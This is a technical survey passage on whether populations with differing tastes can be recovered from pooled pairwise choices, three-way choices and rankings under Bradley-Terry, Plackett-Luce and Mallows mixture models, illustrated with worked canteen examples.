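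Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that two-way comparisons are not enough to learn diverse preferences, however many people answer, and recommend asking people to choose among three options instead. Their lemma justifies this conclusion if f can be any distribution. The conclusion is too strong if everyone shares some taste and the questions make people trade it off against the features they disagree about. The shared taste doesn't have to be universal. If 3% of visitors lack it, at most 6% of visitors can belong to the matched group, because every matched pair must include at least one person who lacks it.

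Whether a shared taste helps in practice depends on the questions and the amount of data. Gautier and Kitamura require features that can take any value, which rules out yes-or-no features and bounded scales. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) studies what can be identified under further assumptions when features vary less. Under Bradley-Terry, small feature differences are enough in principle, but the result then relies heavily on the logistic formula being right.

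Gautier and Kitamura also point out that recovering f is an ill-posed problem, meaning that tiny errors in the percentages can cause large errors in the estimate. Suppose the 40% of P who dislike spice have weight −0.99 instead of −1. No one has an exact opposite now, so exact percentages would fit only this population. But its percentages differ from Q's by at most about 0.09 percentage points. Even with the most informative question about spice, we would need about 1.2 million answers for this gap to reach twice the standard error.

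### What a single question leaves open

The taste-weight model links people's answers to different questions through a shared set of features. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) instead considers each question separately and assumes no formula for the errors. It also allows people to have no strict preference, which a form with only two boxes cannot record.

Score an answer as +1 for soup, −1 for salad and 0 for no strict preference. If one person could answer the same question many times, their answers would have some average, m. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities:

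- The mean preference, μ, is the average of m over the population.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between people. It excludes the randomness in each person's own answers.
- The non-binary share, α, is the average probability that a person has no strict preference.

They assume that people without a strict preference toss a fair coin when the form makes them choose. The share choosing soup is then (1 + μ)/2, so the pool identifies μ. Their theorem shows that τ and α can take any values that satisfy

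0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits follow from the scoring. Someone who has no strict preference a fraction a of the time can't have an average answer m further from zero than 1 − a. Averaging this over everyone gives the limit on α. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every point in the region, so no analysis of these answers could narrow the region.

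In the canteen with 700 slips for soup and 300 for salad, μ is 0.4. Up to 60% of the visitors might have no strict preference, with the other 40% always choosing soup. Or every visitor might have a firm preference, 70% for soup and 30% for salad, which gives the highest possible persistent disagreement, 0.84. An even split leaves the most room, because μ is then zero and three very different populations fit:

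| Population behind a 50% result | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a strict preference each time, but it is equally likely to be either one | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer soup and half always prefer salad | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 1 |

Saravanan and colleagues assumed that undecided visitors choose as if by a fair coin flip because that assumption is the most favourable to two-way choices. If undecided visitors instead always tick the first box, and soup comes first on the form, a 70% result for soup could come from 70% who are undecided and 30% who prefer salad. The true mean preference would then be −0.3, but the fair-coin estimate would be positive.

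The researchers tested the theory only on synthetic data generated from the same constructions they use in their proofs. A rule based on anonymous two-way choices alone performed close to chance when it had to decide whether disagreement was mostly noise, mostly persistent or mostly a lack of strict preference. This result confirms that the algebra works as intended, but isn't evidence about how often human annotators fall into each case. The researchers also warn that persistent disagreement need not reflect different values, since people may consistently interpret a question in different ways.

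The region is so wide partly because the theorem assumes nothing about how a person's answers to different questions are related. In the 60/40 example, when one dish is spicier by 2, τ is about 0.56 in P and 0.09 in Q, and both values lie well inside the region for a 57.6% result. An analyst who accepts the taste-weight model and can rule out exact opposites can work out f from the percentages for many questions, then calculate τ for each. Asking the same person twice, which the paper recommends, identifies τ without that model.

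### What the percentages do determine

Pooled two-way choices show, for each pair of options compared, how often people who compare that pair prefer one option to the other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the collection of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution and treat it as the information the data encode, whatever process produced the answers. Some such distributions do not match any single Bradley-Terry model.

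Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of choosing one dish over another are the difference between their scores, so the log-odds for A over B and B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. In the 60/40 example, with three dishes of spiciness 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds of choosing the spicier dish are about 0.185 for each neighbouring pair. They would be 0.371 for the outer pair under Bradley-Terry, but the actual value is 0.307. With exact percentages, the manager could conclude that the visitors don't all share one Bradley-Terry value model. But P and Q deviate from the Bradley-Terry pattern by exactly the same amount, so the manager can't use the deviation to tell which population is in the canteen.

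Pukdee and colleagues also show that when a single Bradley-Terry model can't fit exactly, it converges to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, averaged over pairs with more weight on those compared more often. If each pair of the three dishes appears equally often, the best single model predicts about 54.1% for neighbouring dishes and 58.1% for the outer pair, while the true figures are 54.6% and 57.6%. The model is within about half a percentage point of the pooled percentages, although in population P it badly misrepresents every visitor.

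A 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, measures this contrast in a simulation. It fits one value model to the pooled answers of two groups, which have opposed preferences over five attributes and answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. When the conflict is strong, the fitted weights are close to zero. The average squared error is 0.008 for the pool but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points for the pool and 25 for a group. In a second test, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different.

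The simulation shows that a model can predict the pool well and the groups poorly. The position paper also claims that when groups have conflicting preferences, no amount of pooled two-way data can identify the groups' shares and preferences. Its experiments can't establish this, because a model with only one set of weights would fail to represent two groups even if the data identified both. Testing the claim would require fitting a model with two groups, or finding two different populations that produce the same percentages, as P and Q do.

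The claim is also false in general, because groups can conflict without being exact opposites. In Zhang and colleagues' five-option example, the two types have different favourites, yet no other pair of types fits the pooled answers.

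## When can a small number of types be recovered from two-way choices alone?

Limiting the number of types makes recovery possible in some cases but does not guarantee it. In the 60/40 example, populations P and Q each consist of two types, and no number of two-way choices can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' five-option example also has two types, but there the pooled percentages fit only one population.

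### Counting percentages and unknowns

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and exact pooled data give one percentage for each pair. Each type has n − 1 unknown scores, because one option's score is fixed by convention. K types also have K − 1 free weights, because the weights add up to 1. The total number of unknowns is therefore K(n − 1) + (K − 1) = Kn − 1.

| Options | Percentages | Unknowns with two types | Unknowns with three types |
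|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

K types need at least 2K + 1 options when K is two or more, so two types need at least five options and three need at least seven. With exactly 2K + 1 options, there is one more percentage than unknowns.

If there are more unknowns than percentages, the population cannot be recovered. For example, two types over four options give seven unknowns but only six percentages. For nearly every such population, the unknowns can vary together continuously without changing any of the percentages, just as x and y can vary in x + y = 10.

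Even enough percentages don't guarantee recovery either, because some may carry the same information. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that two-way choices do not strictly identify a mixture of two or more types, however many options there are. Their proof uses types that differ only in how much they like one option. Suppose half of the canteen's visitors choose soup over any other dish with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.4, and everyone is indifferent among the other dishes. Soup then wins 60% of the time against every other dish, and all other pairs split evenly. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45 would give the same percentages, however many other dishes there were.

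Neither of these populations contains exact opposites. They are still consistent with the earlier result that only one distribution fits if nobody has an exact opposite, because that result used the percentages for arbitrarily small feature differences, and a fixed menu of five dishes supplies only ten percentages.

Even if no percentage is redundant, the equations can have several separate solutions, as x² = 9 does. *Moment varieties of the inverse Gaussian and gamma distributions are nondefective* (2024) describes the gap between finitely many solutions and exactly one for mixtures of k gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves. Such a mixture has 3k − 1 unknowns, and the data are moments, which are averages of powers of the observations. The first 3k − 1 moments narrow the candidates to a finite number. The paper proves that 3k + 2 moments leave only one, up to relabelling, but it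 is still unknown whether fewer would be enough.

### The theorem on two types

Zhang and colleagues prove that two Bradley-Terry types over five or more options are generically identifiable, meaning that they can be recovered in almost all cases, even if the analyst doesn't know their shares. This question had been open despite the model's popularity.

The proof counts the solutions of a system of equations. Let x be the strengths of the options for one type, y their strengths for the other, and p the first type's share. Each pair of options i and j gives one equation:

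p × x_i/(x_i + x_j) + (1 − p) × y_i/(y_i + y_j) = the pooled probability of choosing i over j.

Multiplying out the denominators turns this into a polynomial equation, which contains only sums and products of the unknowns. This step can introduce false solutions in which a denominator is zero. To exclude them, Zhang and colleagues add an unknown t for each pair and require t(x_i + x_j) = 1, which is impossible if the sum is zero. They do the same for the other type. With five options, this gives 30 equations in 29 unknowns.

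The system always has at least two solutions: the true population and the same population with its labels swapped. The task is to show that there are usually no others.

Zhang and colleagues use a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of equations that plays a role similar to the simplified equations produced by elimination in school algebra. They illustrate it with two equations that contain a parameter t:

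x₁x₂ = 2 and t x₁x₂ + x₁ = 1.

A Gröbner basis for them is

x₁ + (2t − 1) = 0 and (2t − 1)x₂ + 2 = 0.

The first equation gives x₁ and the second gives x₂, so there is exactly one solution unless t = ½. When t = ½, the coefficient 2t − 1 is zero and the second equation becomes 2 = 0, which is impossible. The method sets aside every parameter value at which a coefficient in the basis is zero. In the ranking problem, the parameters are the nine numbers that describe the true population.

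For the remaining values, it is enough to count the solutions for one population. If we allow complex numbers, count repeated solutions separately and include solutions at infinity, the number of solutions is the same for almost all parameter values and can only be higher at special ones. If one population has exactly two solutions counted this way, almost every population has at most two. Every population has at least two, the true solution and its relabelled copy, so almost every population has exactly two.

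Solutions at infinity could make this argument fail, because a check on ordinary solutions would miss them. For example, (1 − tx)x = 0 has two solutions, 0 and 1/t, when t is not zero. As t approaches zero, 1/t grows without limit, and at t = 0 only the solution 0 remains. Someone who checked only t = 0 would wrongly conclude that there is usually one solution. The method would not allow that check, because t is a coefficient in the equation and must not be zero.

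Zhang and colleagues made the check at the population from their five-option example, using the computer algebra system Magma, and found that no coefficient is zero there and that the system has exactly two solutions. The excluded populations have measure zero because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. If the system has no other complex solutions, it also has no others among the positive real numbers that can serve as strengths.

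The result for five options extends to any larger number by adding one option at a time. Once choices among the first five have determined both types and their shares, a sixth option adds two unknown strengths, one for each type, and five equations, one for each pairing with an earlier option. Each equation contains the two strengths and their product. If we treat the product as a third unknown, the equations are linear and typically have only one solution.

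A result about almost all populations can fail for every population with a particular share. Populations that split exactly 50/50 have measure zero among all two-type populations, so the theorem would hold even if none of them were identifiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat known shares separately. For a 70/30 split, they prove that both value models are generically identifiable with five or more options, and they say the same procedure can check other splits.

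### Exact opposites are among the exceptions

Zhang and colleagues' example of infinitely many solutions shows how exact opposites fit into the theorem. It generalises the earlier example of two equal groups, one that likes both soup and salad and one that likes neither, by replacing the strengths 3 and 1/3 with t and 1/t. Every pair still splits evenly, so each t above 1 gives a different population with the same pooled answers.

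In each of these populations, one group's strengths are the reciprocals of the other's, so their scores are exact opposites. Populations with opposed groups of unequal shares, like P, and populations with an indifferent type, like Q, cannot be recovered either.

Both kinds of population are exceptions to the theorem. A general two-type population over five options has nine free numbers. If the second type must be either the exact opposite of the first or indifferent, its four scores are no longer free, which leaves five. Such populations therefore have measure zero in the nine-dimensional space, so the theorem is consistent with the opposite-tastes lemma, which shows only that some populations are not recoverable.

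The theorem also assumes exactly two types. It shows that no other two-type population fits, but it does not rule out three types. A three-type population over five options has 14 unknowns, so ten percentages could not single one out. The percentages provide a partial check on the two-type assumption, because two-type populations have only nine unknowns and most possible sets of ten percentages fit none of them. With exact data, a mismatch would prove that two Bradley-Terry types are not enough, but with a finite sample, a small mismatch could be due to chance.

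### Populations close to an exception

Identifiable populations lie arbitrarily close to every exception, and the closer they are, the more answers it takes to identify them.

Suppose 60% of visitors share one value model and 40% have nearly the opposite one, so that for each pair of dishes the minority's log-odds are within ε of the negative of the majority's. If ε were zero, this population would produce the same percentages as one in which 20% hold the majority view and 80% are indifferent. The logistic function's slope is never more than ¼, so the two populations' percentages differ by at most 0.4 × ε/4 = 0.1ε. For a gap of that size to reach twice the standard error, the pool needs about 1/(0.1ε)² answers.

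| ε | Largest gap in any percentage | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 percentage point | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 0.01 percentage points | 100 million |

If the minority is ten times closer to an exact opposite, the analyst needs a hundred times as much data, so no finite sample size is enough for every identifiable population. These figures understate the data needed, because they assume that the analyst only has to choose between two known candidates rather than estimate all nine unknowns.

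Near-duplicate types are even harder to detect. Suppose two equally large types differ by at most D in their log-odds on any pair. A single type with their average scores would produce nearly the same pooled percentages, so distinguishing two types from one takes at least about 4,000/D⁴ answers, or around 2.5 million for D = 0.2. But treating near-duplicates as one type loses little, whereas mistaking an opposed minority for indifferent people could hide 40% of the population.

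How often near-opposites occur depends on why people disagree. If the two types' scores for five dishes are unrelated, four score differences must all be nearly reversed, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to ε⁴. But if one feature, such as spiciness, determines all the scores, people who like spice and people who dislike it are near-opposites whenever their tastes are about equally strong. That is only one coincidence, so adding more dishes doesn't make it less likely. Populations whose scores all depend on one feature also have measure zero among populations whose scores can vary freely, so the two-type theorem doesn't establish that they are recoverable.

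Calling the exceptions pathological is therefore more convincing for a varied menu than for questions about a single divisive issue. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial number of answers is enough. In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, Oh and Shah (2014) prove a polynomial bound for a method that uses several comparisons known to come from the same type, but the constants in the bound depend on how distinct the types are.

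### Three or more types

Zhang and colleagues prove their result only for two types, although they note that their framework could in principle handle more. The calculation grows quickly with the number of types. Three types need at least seven options, and the same method of excluding zero denominators would give 84 equations in 83 unknowns. They say that software can do the necessary check, at least when the system is not too large.

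The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (January 2026) says that the two-type theorem closes a long-standing gap and that many others remain open. It mentions no corresponding theorem for three or more types observed only through two-way choices, and none seems to have appeared since. Generic recovery may well be possible with enough options, but this is a conjecture. There are certainly exceptions, because two of the three types may be exact opposites.

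*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) nevertheless fits larger mixtures, with up to five Bradley-Terry types, to two-way choices among 50 items. It mainly studies language models, treating one model's repeated answers as if they came from several types. Fifty items give 1,225 percentages, far more than the 249 unknowns of five ordinary types.

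Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations whose types they knew. With one type, the estimated scores were almost perfect. In an example with five types, the correlation between true and estimated scores was still 0.95, and most of the error was in the types with the smallest shares. Recovery failed when there were many types with similar scores, or when random choices dominated. They report faithful recovery for up to four types, but the simulation settings they list include one, two, three and five types, but not four.

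These results are encouraging for types with unrelated or moderately similar tastes, but they don't test opposed tastes, because the correlation between the types' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Simulations also can't prove that only one population fits the percentages. The method starts from prior assumptions about the scores and shares, and these can favour one population even if others fit equally well.

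Their model also introduces a new ambiguity, because each type tosses a fair coin some fraction α of the time instead of following its scores. Write w for a type's share and σ for its Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A over B. The pooled probability is then

½ + the sum over types of w(1 − α)(σ − ½).

The data therefore depend on a type's share and its coin-tossing rate only through the product w(1 − α). Suppose two types have equal shares, and the first tosses a coin 20% of the time and the second 60%. The products are 0.4 and 0.2. Shares of 75% and 25% give the same products if the rates are about 47% and 20%. These products are consistent with any share from 40% to 80% for the first type, and only the prior assumptions can favour one value. The range is narrow if there is little coin-tossing. Otherwise, an estimated share may reflect the prior assumptions more than the population.

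Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to data from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The largest type, with a share of 59%, tends to protect children and pregnant women. A second type, with 26%, protects doctors and executives over them, and a third has the remaining 15%. If the second type were the exact reverse of the first, the data could not distinguish it from people choosing at random. It is probably not an exact reverse, so the answers may contain some evidence for it, but the closer the two types are to opposites, the weaker that evidence is. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have not independently validated the types they infer.

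*MoPLEx* trained a small language model on synthetic preferences and measured how often it assigned answers to the correct type. With two-way choices and three or four types, it did no better than random guessing. This seems to count against recovery from two-way choices, but assigning answers is harder than recovering the mixture, as the five-option example showed. Suppose three equally large types never make mistakes, and each is equally likely to prefer either option in any pair, independently of the others. Someone who knew all three value models could still assign only about 58% of single answers correctly, compared with 33% by guessing, because most answers are shared by two or three types. If the synthetic types resembled these, the training probably failed to find them, but one algorithm's failure doesn't show that the pooled percentages fit more than one mixture.

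## What do rankings and choices among three or more options add?

Two-way choices hide part of the disagreement in a population because exactly opposite tastes cancel. A third option on the menu stops them from cancelling. Suppose the canteen offers one dish with spiciness 2 and two dishes with spiciness 0, and each visitor ticks a favourite. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a visitor with taste weight β picks the spicy dish with probability

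e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + 2).

This is 0.787 for a weight of +1, 0.333 for a weight of 0 and 0.0634 for a weight of −1. In the 60/40 example, the share of visitors who pick the spicy dish is therefore

in P: 0.6 × 0.787 + 0.4 × 0.0634 = 49.8%

in Q: 0.2 × 0.787 + 0.8 × 0.333 = 42.4%.

Fewer than 200 answers would make this gap twice as large as its standard error.

The difference comes from how likely an indifferent visitor is to pick the spicy dish. In a two-way choice, an indifferent visitor picks the spicier dish half of the time, and two visitors with opposite tastes also average half. With three dishes, an indifferent visitor picks the spicy one a third of the time. Liking spice raises that probability by 45 percentage points, but disliking it equally strongly lowers it by only 27, so the two opposed visitors average 42.5%. Such pairs make up 80% of P, while the corresponding 80% of Q are indifferent.

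A menu with a mild, a medium and a hot dish separates the populations even better. If the three have spiciness 0, 2 and 4, visitors with a weight of +1 or −1 pick the medium dish only 11.7% of the time, because each has a better option at one end of the scale. Indifferent visitors pick it a third of the time. The medium dish therefore gets 11.7% of the choices in P and 29.0% in Q, so its share reflects how strong people's tastes are, regardless of whether they like or dislike spice.

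### Why the spread of tastes becomes visible

The earlier power series for two-way choices had only odd powers after the constant, so the average square of people's tastes never appeared. For one option against two others that are alike, let z = β·d be the difference in score. The probability of choosing the odd one out is

e^z / (e^z + 2) = 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 − z³/81 − …

Averaging over the population gives

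P(d) = 1/3 + 2E[β·d]/9 + E[(β·d)²]/27 − E[(β·d)³]/81 − …

The new squared term appears because the curvature of the choice probability at a value p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at one half but not at one third. In the 60/40 example, the average square is 1 in P and 0.2 in Q, so the two populations now give different percentages.

When the options have several features, small differences between them in every direction reveal the variance of each taste weight and the correlations between weights. The manager could learn, for example, whether visitors who like spice also tend to like salt, even though each visitor answers only one question.

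### When the whole distribution of tastes is identifiable

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that such choices can determine the entire distribution of taste weights, f, without any assumption about its shape or the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for feedback on language models, and base on it their advice to ask for a favourite out of three. It has four conditions:

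- Extreme tastes are rare enough. Let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be the population averages of the length of β, its square, its cube and so on. All of them must be finite, and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This is Carleman's condition, and it limits how fast the averages can grow.
- The features of each option vary around zero. They must be able to take every combination of values in some region that contains zero, though the region can be small.
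- People's tastes are independent of the features of the options they see.
- People choose from at least three options.

The proof starts with every option's features at zero, where everyone picks each of the n options with probability 1/n, whatever their tastes. As the features move away from zero, the percentages therefore change in a way that depends only on tastes. The rate of change gives the average of β·d, the curvature gives the average of its square, and each further derivative gives the average of the next power.

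This works only if no power of z is missing from the series. The coefficient of each power is a nonzero factor times the value at −(n − 1) of a polynomial with integer coefficients, the first and last of which are 1. The only integers that can be roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1. A power can therefore be missing only if n = 2, and in that case all the even powers after the constant are missing.

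The last step recovers the distribution from the averages. Two different distributions can have the same average for every power, but Carleman's condition rules this out. Bell curves, uniform distributions and exponential distributions satisfy the condition, but the lognormal distribution, which economists often use for a taste that must be positive, does not. In that case f could still be unique, but this argument doesn't prove it.

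The theorem needs only local variation in the features, while the related work requires them to take very large values. But small differences between options provide little information. If the spicy dish has spiciness 0.5 instead of 2, the gap between P and Q shrinks from 7.3 percentage points to 0.7, and separating them takes about 18,000 answers instead of fewer than 200. Finer details of f depend on higher powers, which are even harder to estimate.

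### Do the conditions hold for chatbot replies?

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that the conditions have natural interpretations for language models. A data set needs enough variation in qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and coherence, and developers assign prompts to annotators at random, which supports independence. In their simulations, three-way choices also worked better for the opposed personalities. The conditions are plausible for only some features of text and some ways of collecting answers.

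Replies must be able to differ slightly from one another in any direction. Their features don't need to be near zero, because only differences between options affect a choice. Length and formality can vary this way, but whether a reply refuses a request is closer to a yes-or-no feature, which can't change by a small amount. The features also must not always move together. If more informative replies were always proportionally longer, choices would reveal how much people value information and length together, but not separately. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the features and that each person's score is a weighted sum of them. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question.

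Independence is a reasonable assumption for paid annotators who receive random prompts and replies, but much less so for people who rate replies to their own questions. Programmers might see mostly replies with code while students see mostly essays, so a difference in the pooled choices could reflect either the replies or the tastes of the people who saw them.

The logistic formula is also doubtful when options are near-duplicates, as several replies by the same model to one prompt can be. According to the formula, an indifferent visitor offered one spicy dish and two identical mild ones picks the spicy dish a third of the time. But the visitor might first choose between spicy and mild, and only then between the two mild dishes, in which case they would pick the spicy dish half the time. If everyone chose this way, the second mild dish would add no information, and P and Q would both give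 57.6%, as they did with two dishes. This objection is strongest against the proof, which depends on choices between options that are almost alike. It applies less to the example with mild, medium and hot dishes, because no two of those are alike.

### Full rankings from a fixed number of types

A ranking contains more information than a favourite, but even complete rankings don't always identify a mixture. Zhao and colleagues proved that a Plackett-Luce mixture of k types is not strictly identifiable when there are at most 2k − 1 options. For two types and three options, their construction gives examples such as this one:

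| Population | Share of visitors | Strength of soup | Strength of salad | Strength of pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In both populations, soup comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Salad and pasta are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other. Yet both types in the first population like soup best, while a fifth of visitors in the second like it least.

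Zhao and colleagues find such pairs by treating types as columns of a matrix. Each column lists the probabilities that one type gives to all m! rankings of m options. A population's distribution is the average of its types' columns, weighted by their shares. If two different populations of k types have the same distribution, subtracting one average from the other gives a weighted sum of up to 2k columns that equals zero. The weights are not all zero, so the columns are linearly dependent and the matrix has a rank below 2k. If the rank is 2k for every set of 2k different types, no two different populations of k types have the same distribution, and the mixture is identifiable.

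The types in the soup example differ only in how much they like soup, so the position of soup is the only informative part of a ranking. With three dishes there are three positions, so each column effectively contains three numbers, and any four such columns are linearly dependent. With m dishes there are m positions, so any 2k such columns are linearly dependent when m is at most 2k − 1.

Shares must be positive, so the dependence gives two populations of k types only if k of the weights are positive and k are negative. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights can alternate in sign when the types are ordered by how much they like soup. The positive weights, rescaled to add up to 1, become the shares in one population. The negative weights, with their signs flipped and rescaled the same way, become the shares in the other. This is why the soup strengths of the two populations interleave,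 with 0.2 and 0.6 in one and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other.

With a fourth dish, soup can also be ranked fourth. If each type likes salad, pasta and rice equally, a dependence between four columns would make all four soup strengths roots of the same cubic polynomial. A cubic has at most three different roots, so two of the types would have to be identical. Zhao and colleagues extend this argument to all types and prove that two types over four or more options are strictly identifiable. Unlike the theorem on two types that uses only two-way choices, this result has no exceptions for exact opposites or indifferent types.

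An identifiable difference can again be small. If we add rice to the soup example, with the same strength as salad and pasta within each type, soup comes second in 25.9% of rankings in the first population and 27.4% in the second. That gap reaches twice its standard error at about 3,500 rankings.

For larger mixtures, Zhao and colleagues show generic identifiability for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types when the number of options, m, is at least six. Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number and ! is the factorial. The result covers up to two types for six or seven options, six types for eight or nine, and 24 types for ten or eleven. With eight options, for example, mixtures of five or six types have exceptions, but these have measure zero.

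The proof splits each ranking into three parts. With eight options, it uses two groups of three and one pair. Under Plackett-Luce, once we know a person's type, the order of the options within one group gives no information about the order within another. One ranking therefore works like three independent answers by the same person, with six, six and two possible values. A theorem of Allman, Matias and Rhodes says that three such answers, with n₁, n₂ and n₃ possible values, generically identify k types if

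min(k, n₁) + min(k, n₂) + min(k, n₃) ≥ 2k + 2.

For two to six types, the left side is k + k + 2, so the condition holds. This argument doesn't work for pooled two-way choices because they never show several answers from the same person.

### The Irish voting blocs

None of these guarantees covers Gormley and Murphy's Irish election analysis, which has four voting blocs and five options. Strict identifiability is impossible for four types with fewer than eight options, and the generic theorem also requires at least eight.

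Rankings of five alternatives have 119 free probabilities, while the model has only 19 unknowns: four strengths for each of the four blocs, plus three free shares. These counts allow a unique solution but don't guarantee one, as Goodman's example of four yes-or-no questions showed.

Zhao and colleagues prove non-identifiability using types that differ in how much they like a single option. Real voting blocs probably differ about several candidates, so the fitted blocs may well be unique. An analyst could check whether every small change in the 19 unknowns alters the predicted ballots. If it does, there is no continuous range of equally good alternatives near the fitted blocs. A very different set of blocs could still fit equally well, and Zhao and colleagues warn that ruling this out can be computationally hard.

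### Partial rankings

Few people would rank every option on a long list. Zhao and Xia study three shorter formats: a ranked list of someone's top few options, a complete ranking of a smaller set, and a favourite from a smaller set. Suppose the data contain top lists of up to l₁ options and rankings of sets of up to l₂ options, with l₂ = 1 if there are no such rankings. A mixture of k types is then not strictly identifiable if l₁ + l₂ is at most 2k − 1, no matter how many options exist. The same limit applies if people choose only a favourite from each set.

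The soup example shows why more dishes don't help if the sets remain small. Suppose there are 50 other dishes, and each type likes them all as much as salad. In both populations, soup wins 66.7% of two-way choices and 52.0% of three-way choices. It wins 43.4% of four-way choices in the first population and 42.9% in the second, so only the larger sets distinguish the populations. Detecting this difference takes about 39,000 four-way choices.

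The table gives the main results for mixtures with a fixed number of types. "Every population" means strict identifiability, and "almost every" means generic identifiability.

| Model | Data | Number of types | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | Rankings of at most 2k − 1 options | k, at least two | Not every population |
| Plackett-Luce | Rankings of four or more options | Two | Every population |
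| Plackett-Luce | Rankings of m options, at least six | Up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! | Almost every population |
| Plackett-Luce | Top three out of four or more options | Two | Every population |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two out of four or more options, and two-way choices | Two | Every population |
| Plackett-Luce | Favourites from sets of two, three and four | Two | Every population |
| Plackett-Luce | Favourites from sets of three, with four or more options | Two | Almost every population |
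| Plackett-Luce | Favourites from sets of two and three | Two, known to be equally large | Every population |
| Plackett-Luce | Favourites from sets of every size, with three or more options | Two, with known unequal shares | Almost every population |
| Mallows | Rankings of enough options | Any fixed number | Every population |

For favourites from sets of two, three and four, Zhao and Xia reconstruct information about rankings from answers that may all come from different people. Consider visitors who would choose salad from salad, pasta and rice. If soup joins the menu, each of them either still chooses salad or now ranks soup first and salad second. Therefore

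P(soup first, salad second) = P(salad from salad, pasta and rice) − P(salad from all four dishes).

The manager can estimate the two probabilities on the right from separate groups of visitors. But the equation assumes that adding soup doesn't change how people rank the other dishes. That assumption fails for diners like the one who switched from chicken to steak after seeing frog's legs on the menu.

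This approach needs relatively few questions. Zhao and Xia divide a long list into sets of four that share one option, which puts the strengths from different sets on a common scale. A list of 100 options needs 33 sets. If the two types are equally large, however, one shared option isn't enough to show which type in one set corresponds to which type in another. Sets that share two options can resolve this if the types differ in how they compare those two.

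Zhao and Xia described strict identifiability for three or more types as an open question in 2019, but they showed how results for full rankings extend to partial ones. If rankings of m′ options identify k types, then with a larger set of options, top lists of l₁ options and rankings of sets of l₂ options together also identify k types, provided l₁ + l₂ is at least m′. For example, top-four lists together with rankings of every set of four options generically identify up to six types.

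### Choices from pairs and triples

Smaller sets can be enough if the analyst knows the types' shares. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, restates a 2018 theorem by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins about two types that each make up half of the population. With at least three options, choices from pairs and triples strictly identify both value models, even if the two types are exact opposites.

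Choices among three options can distinguish the two earlier canteen populations whose two-way choices all split evenly. In the first, half of the visitors like both soup and salad and half like neither. In the second, half prefer soup and half prefer salad. If visitors choose among soup, salad and pasta, pasta gets 37.1% of the choices in the first population and 23.1% in the second. Its share is higher in the first because many of the visitors who like neither soup nor salad choose pasta, while everyone in the second likes either soup or salad better than pasta.

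With unequal shares, three options can fail to identify the types even if the analyst knows the shares. Tang proves that these failures have measure zero, and reduces finding alternative solutions to solving polynomial equations of degree four in one unknown. Tang also conjectures from numerical experiments that there are no failures with four options. Zhao and Xia's theorem on favourites from sets of two, three and four appears to settle this conjecture, because it covers every two-type mixture over four options even if the shares are unknown.

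Assuming that the analyst knows the shares is a strong assumption, since in many applications the shares are what the analyst wants to learn. The analyst may know them if the types correspond to groups of known size, such as age groups in a census, but an analyst who doesn't know the types usually doesn't know their sizes either. Tang leaves open how to estimate the shares efficiently. Tang's algorithm for unequal shares also requires people to choose from almost the entire list, and the number of answers it needs is proportional to n³ for n options. For two equal types, the sets contain only two or three options, and the number of answers needed about each set doesn't grow with n.

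Zhang and colleagues show that choices from triples alone generically identify two types over four or more options. Four options form four triples, and each triple gives two free percentages, so triples give eight percentages for seven unknowns. Two-way choices among the same four options give only six.

### Mallows mixtures

Mixtures are easier to identify from rankings under a different model of mistakes, the Mallows model. Each type has a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the opposite order to the central ranking. If φ is ½ and the central ranking is soup, salad, pasta, that ranking has a probability of 38.1% and the reverse has a probability of 4.8%.

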